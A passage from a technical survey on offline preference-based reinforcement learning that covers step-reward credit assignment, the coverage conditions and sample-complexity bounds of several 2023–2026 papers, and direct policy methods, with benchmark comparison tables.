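Another remedy is to improve the step rewards. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that rewards from per-step scoring were almost flat within a clip, while the true reward rose sharply at a few moments. They argue that the loss stops pushing two clips' rewards apart once the preferred clip is ahead. That overstates the effect, since the gradient when the clips' total rewards differ by 2 is still about a quarter of its size when the totals are equal. But over 50 steps, a difference of 2 requires an average difference of only 0.04 per step, so nearly flat rewards can fit the labels well.

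Their method, SPW, uses one expert demonstration to decide which steps matter. For each step t of a labelled clip, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d_t. The step's weight is

w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / sum over all steps j of exp(−d_j / τ)

and the Bradley-Terry model compares weighted sums of rewards. With τ = 0.7, the best value in their tests, distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 give weights of 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. A label then changes the first step's reward about 13 times as strongly as the last one's. As τ grows, the weights become equal and ordinary per-step scoring returns.

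The table gives average success over eight Meta-World tasks, all with implicit Q-learning.

| Reward learning | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step scoring | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| Preference Transformer | 43.3% | 49.6% |
| OPRL | 46.2% | 50.4% |
| LiRE | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| SPW | 61.8% | 68.7% |

The comparison gives SPW an advantage because the other methods had no demonstration. A fairer baseline is a version of D-REX, which uses the same demonstration to create extra comparisons. It averaged 49.7% with 100 labels. In a test with 200 human labels, SPW closed a box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for the Preference Transformer and 2% for D-REX.

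On one task, Gao and colleagues also found that the distribution of SPW's learned rewards was much closer to that of the true rewards. This shows that the rewards are no longer flat, but not that the high ones fall on the right steps. The weighting may also work badly for mistakes. The moment when a robot drops an object probably resembles nothing in the demonstration, so it gets little weight, and a label caused by the drop barely changes the reward for that moment.

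### When labels on whole trajectories are enough

Whether labels can rule out a bad path depends on which behaviour the pool covers. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two measures of coverage for a target policy, usually the best one:

C_step = largest ratio d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

C_traj = largest ratio d(trajectory) / μ(trajectory)

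Here d is a probability under the target policy and μ is the same probability in the data. For C_step, these are the probabilities of being in state s and taking action a at step h. If two actions are equally common in the data and the target policy always takes the same one, C_step is 2. C_traj is 2 raised to the number of steps, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192.

In the example of A and B, half the recordings follow A and half follow B. Each half of the best path appears in half the recordings, so C_step is 2. The whole path never appears, so C_traj is infinite.

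Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_step isn't enough in general. For any C_step above 1 and trajectories of at least two steps, there are problems in which every method falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times min(C_step − 1, 1), however many labels it has. This holds even if the true reward depends only on the current step. If C_traj is finite, the number of labels needed must in general grow with it.

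Their own method handles the uncertainty by keeping every reward that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. For each policy, it finds the smallest lead over a reference, such as the average recording, under any of these rewards. It then chooses the policy whose smallest lead is greatest. Suppose it keeps both rewards in the example. The average recording scores 3.5 under each, and the policies' leads over it are as follows.

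| Path | True reward | Learned reward | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Start of A, end of B | −2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Start of B, end of A | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The method selects A, the better recording. With N labelled pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, its policy falls short of the target by at most

√( c · C_r² · κ² · log(M / δ) / N )

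Here c is a fixed constant, and M counts the essentially different rewards the model can represent. For a linear reward, log M grows roughly with the number of weights. κ is the inverse slope of the preference curve at the largest possible difference in return. C_r is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the error in the target's average lead to the typical error on labelled pairs. It is at most √C_traj if the reference is the distribution from which one trajectory in each pair was drawn.

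The encoding affects both M and C_r. If the score is linear in three summed features, enough labels on pairs that differ in all three directions determine the score of every path, including joined paths that nobody recorded. A model that can give any score to any trajectory has C_r equal to √C_traj in the worst case. This guarantee is hard to use directly because finding the policy is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues note. They suggest an approximation that turns the set of possible rewards into a penalty.

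### An apparent contradiction

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a more optimistic result, in which C_step is sufficient. They fit step rewards so that their sums match the recorded returns, label the transitions and run any offline algorithm. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^1.5 · √( C_step · log(K / δ) / n )

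where H is the number of steps, K the number of candidate rewards and n the number of labelled trajectories. They extend the result to preferences.

The two papers probably conflict because they make different assumptions about the data. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories, while Jia and colleagues assume that one policy generated them all and chose each action from the current state alone. At the crossing in the example, such a policy would continue along A or B regardless of how it had arrived. The pool would then contain all four paths, and their labels would show that the split was wrong.

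Many real pools mix trajectories from several policies, such as the saved copies in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment. A copy that does well or badly in one half of a run tends to do the same in the other, so runs with one good half and one bad half will be rare. The optimistic bound can still apply to each copy separately, but then it depends only on that copy's trajectories and coverage.

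Labelling the pool once fixes the reward before training, so Jia and colleagues' main bound for the final policy uses the largest C_step of any policy that training might produce. Pessimistic methods have a weaker requirement, since they need good coverage only of the policy they are compared with.

### What long trajectories cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how the number of labels grows with length. Their algorithm, OPAC, learns step rewards and a value function together and evaluates each policy pessimistically. Each label is a possibly noisy measurement of a trajectory's return, with step rewards between 0 and 1. If the model can represent the true reward and the necessary value functions, the shortfall is at most about

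H² · √( C_step / n )

apart from constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H²/√n in general, even with two actions, one state per step and C_step at most 2.

Doubling the number of steps therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories for a fixed shortfall. But a return can be as large as H, so fixing the shortfall as a fraction of H is often more sensible. Doubling the length then requires four times as many trajectories. The glucose runs are 30 times as long as the epidemic runs, so they would need 900 times as many labels for the same relative accuracy. With a reward label on every step, the known lower bound grows only 30-fold.

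Ren and Xie obtain the same H² factor for preferences, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference curve. They treat that curve as fixed, but returns can range from 0 to H. In the bound by Zhan and colleagues, the constant κ is about 485 million if returns can differ by 20. These constants may matter more than H² for long trajectories with large differences in return, because almost every label is predictable from the returns.

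The results so far concern sums of rewards. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^H. The problem resembles guessing the setting of a lock with H two-way switches, where a random attempt almost always fails and reveals almost nothing about which switches were right. At 20 steps, even 100,000 labelled trajectories can leave an expected shortfall of at least 0.2, where perfect success is worth 1.

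They also identify nonlinear scores that are learnable with a reasonable number of labels. These scores must preserve enough of the differences between step rewards and be calculable step by step from the end of the trajectory. The method requires a known rule for combining the steps, so it can't handle a doctor who reacts to total insulin in a way that nobody has written down.

### Policies without a separate reward model

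Some methods skip the reward model and train a policy directly on the comparisons. They still have to turn each trajectory into a score, so the choice of encoding still matters when training the policy.

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, read the whole trajectory with a transformer that outputs a vector z. Their method, OPPO, trains a policy to reproduce each recorded trajectory when it receives that trajectory's z. It also learns a vector z* for ideal behaviour, using the loss

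max( distance(z*, preferred) − distance(z*, rejected) + m, 0 )

where m is a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero if the preferred trajectory is at distance 1 and the rejected one at 3. If the distances are 2 and 1.5, the loss is 1.5, and training moves z* and the two vectors. To act, the policy receives z*, much as the successor-measure policies receive a learned vector.

The distance to z* ranks whole trajectories, and it does not need to be converted to step rewards because the policy takes the vector as an input. This avoids joining steps whose rewards were overestimated, but the policy may not have learned what to do when z* is far from every recorded z. In tests on nine locomotion datasets, the policy averaged 79.7 with z* and 64.7 with the vector of the best recording. A Decision Transformer trained on a learned reward averaged 75.9. These results used up to 50,000 simulated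 labels. On Hopper, reducing the number of labels to 500 lowered the average from 94.4 to 83.6.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trains a Q-function and calculates the reward it implies:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ the discount factor. The Bradley-Terry model compares sums of these implied rewards. This is per-step scoring with the reward written in terms of Q, and a label on a clip still leaves the split between its steps uncertain.

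*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2024) adopts the regret view of preferences that Knox and colleagues tested. Its score for a clip is

sum over t of γ^t · α · log π(a_t | s_t)

where α is a constant. Under a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, α · log π for the best policy equals the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. In predictable tasks, undiscounted advantages add up to minus the regret. The method therefore avoids recalculating the best possible value after every update, which made regret hard to use with a reward model.

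This too is per-step scoring, with the same uncertainty about single steps. The score also depends on clip length. If every action has a probability of 0.5 and α and γ are 1, a 10-step clip scores −6.9 and a 20-step clip scores −13.9, so comparing clips of unequal length requires care. The loss uses only labelled clips, so the rest of the pool contributes only through imitation. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels, by contrast, can score every transition in the pool.

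The next table compares the average scores of such methods with those of methods that learn a reward first. DPPO is the direct method used in the earlier pen experiment.

| Benchmark and labels | Reported by | Without a reward model | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 4 datasets, human | Kang and colleagues | OPPO 95.6 | Preference Transformer 83.7 |
| Robosuite, 4 datasets, human | Kang and colleagues | OPPO 88.8 | Preference Transformer 74.7 |
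| Locomotion, 9 datasets, human | Tu and colleagues | DPPO 64.9 | Implicit Q-learning 73.3 |
| Meta-World, 8 tasks, 100 simulated | Gao and colleagues | Inverse Preference Learning 23.9 | Per-step scoring 45.3 |
| Meta-World, 8 tasks, 200 simulated | Gao and colleagues | Inverse Preference Learning 29.5 | Per-step scoring 42.5 |

In every row, the better result comes from the kind of method the reporting researchers were proposing. The Meta-World rows are the most informative about scarce labels, because the D4RL locomotion datasets can produce good policies even with wrong rewards. With 100 labels, Inverse Preference Learning did worse than plain per-step scoring on seven of the eight tasks. With 200 labels, it did worse on four. OPPO has the strongest results of the direct methods, but they come from three runs per dataset on benchmarks where different implementations of the same method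 have differed by more than ten points.
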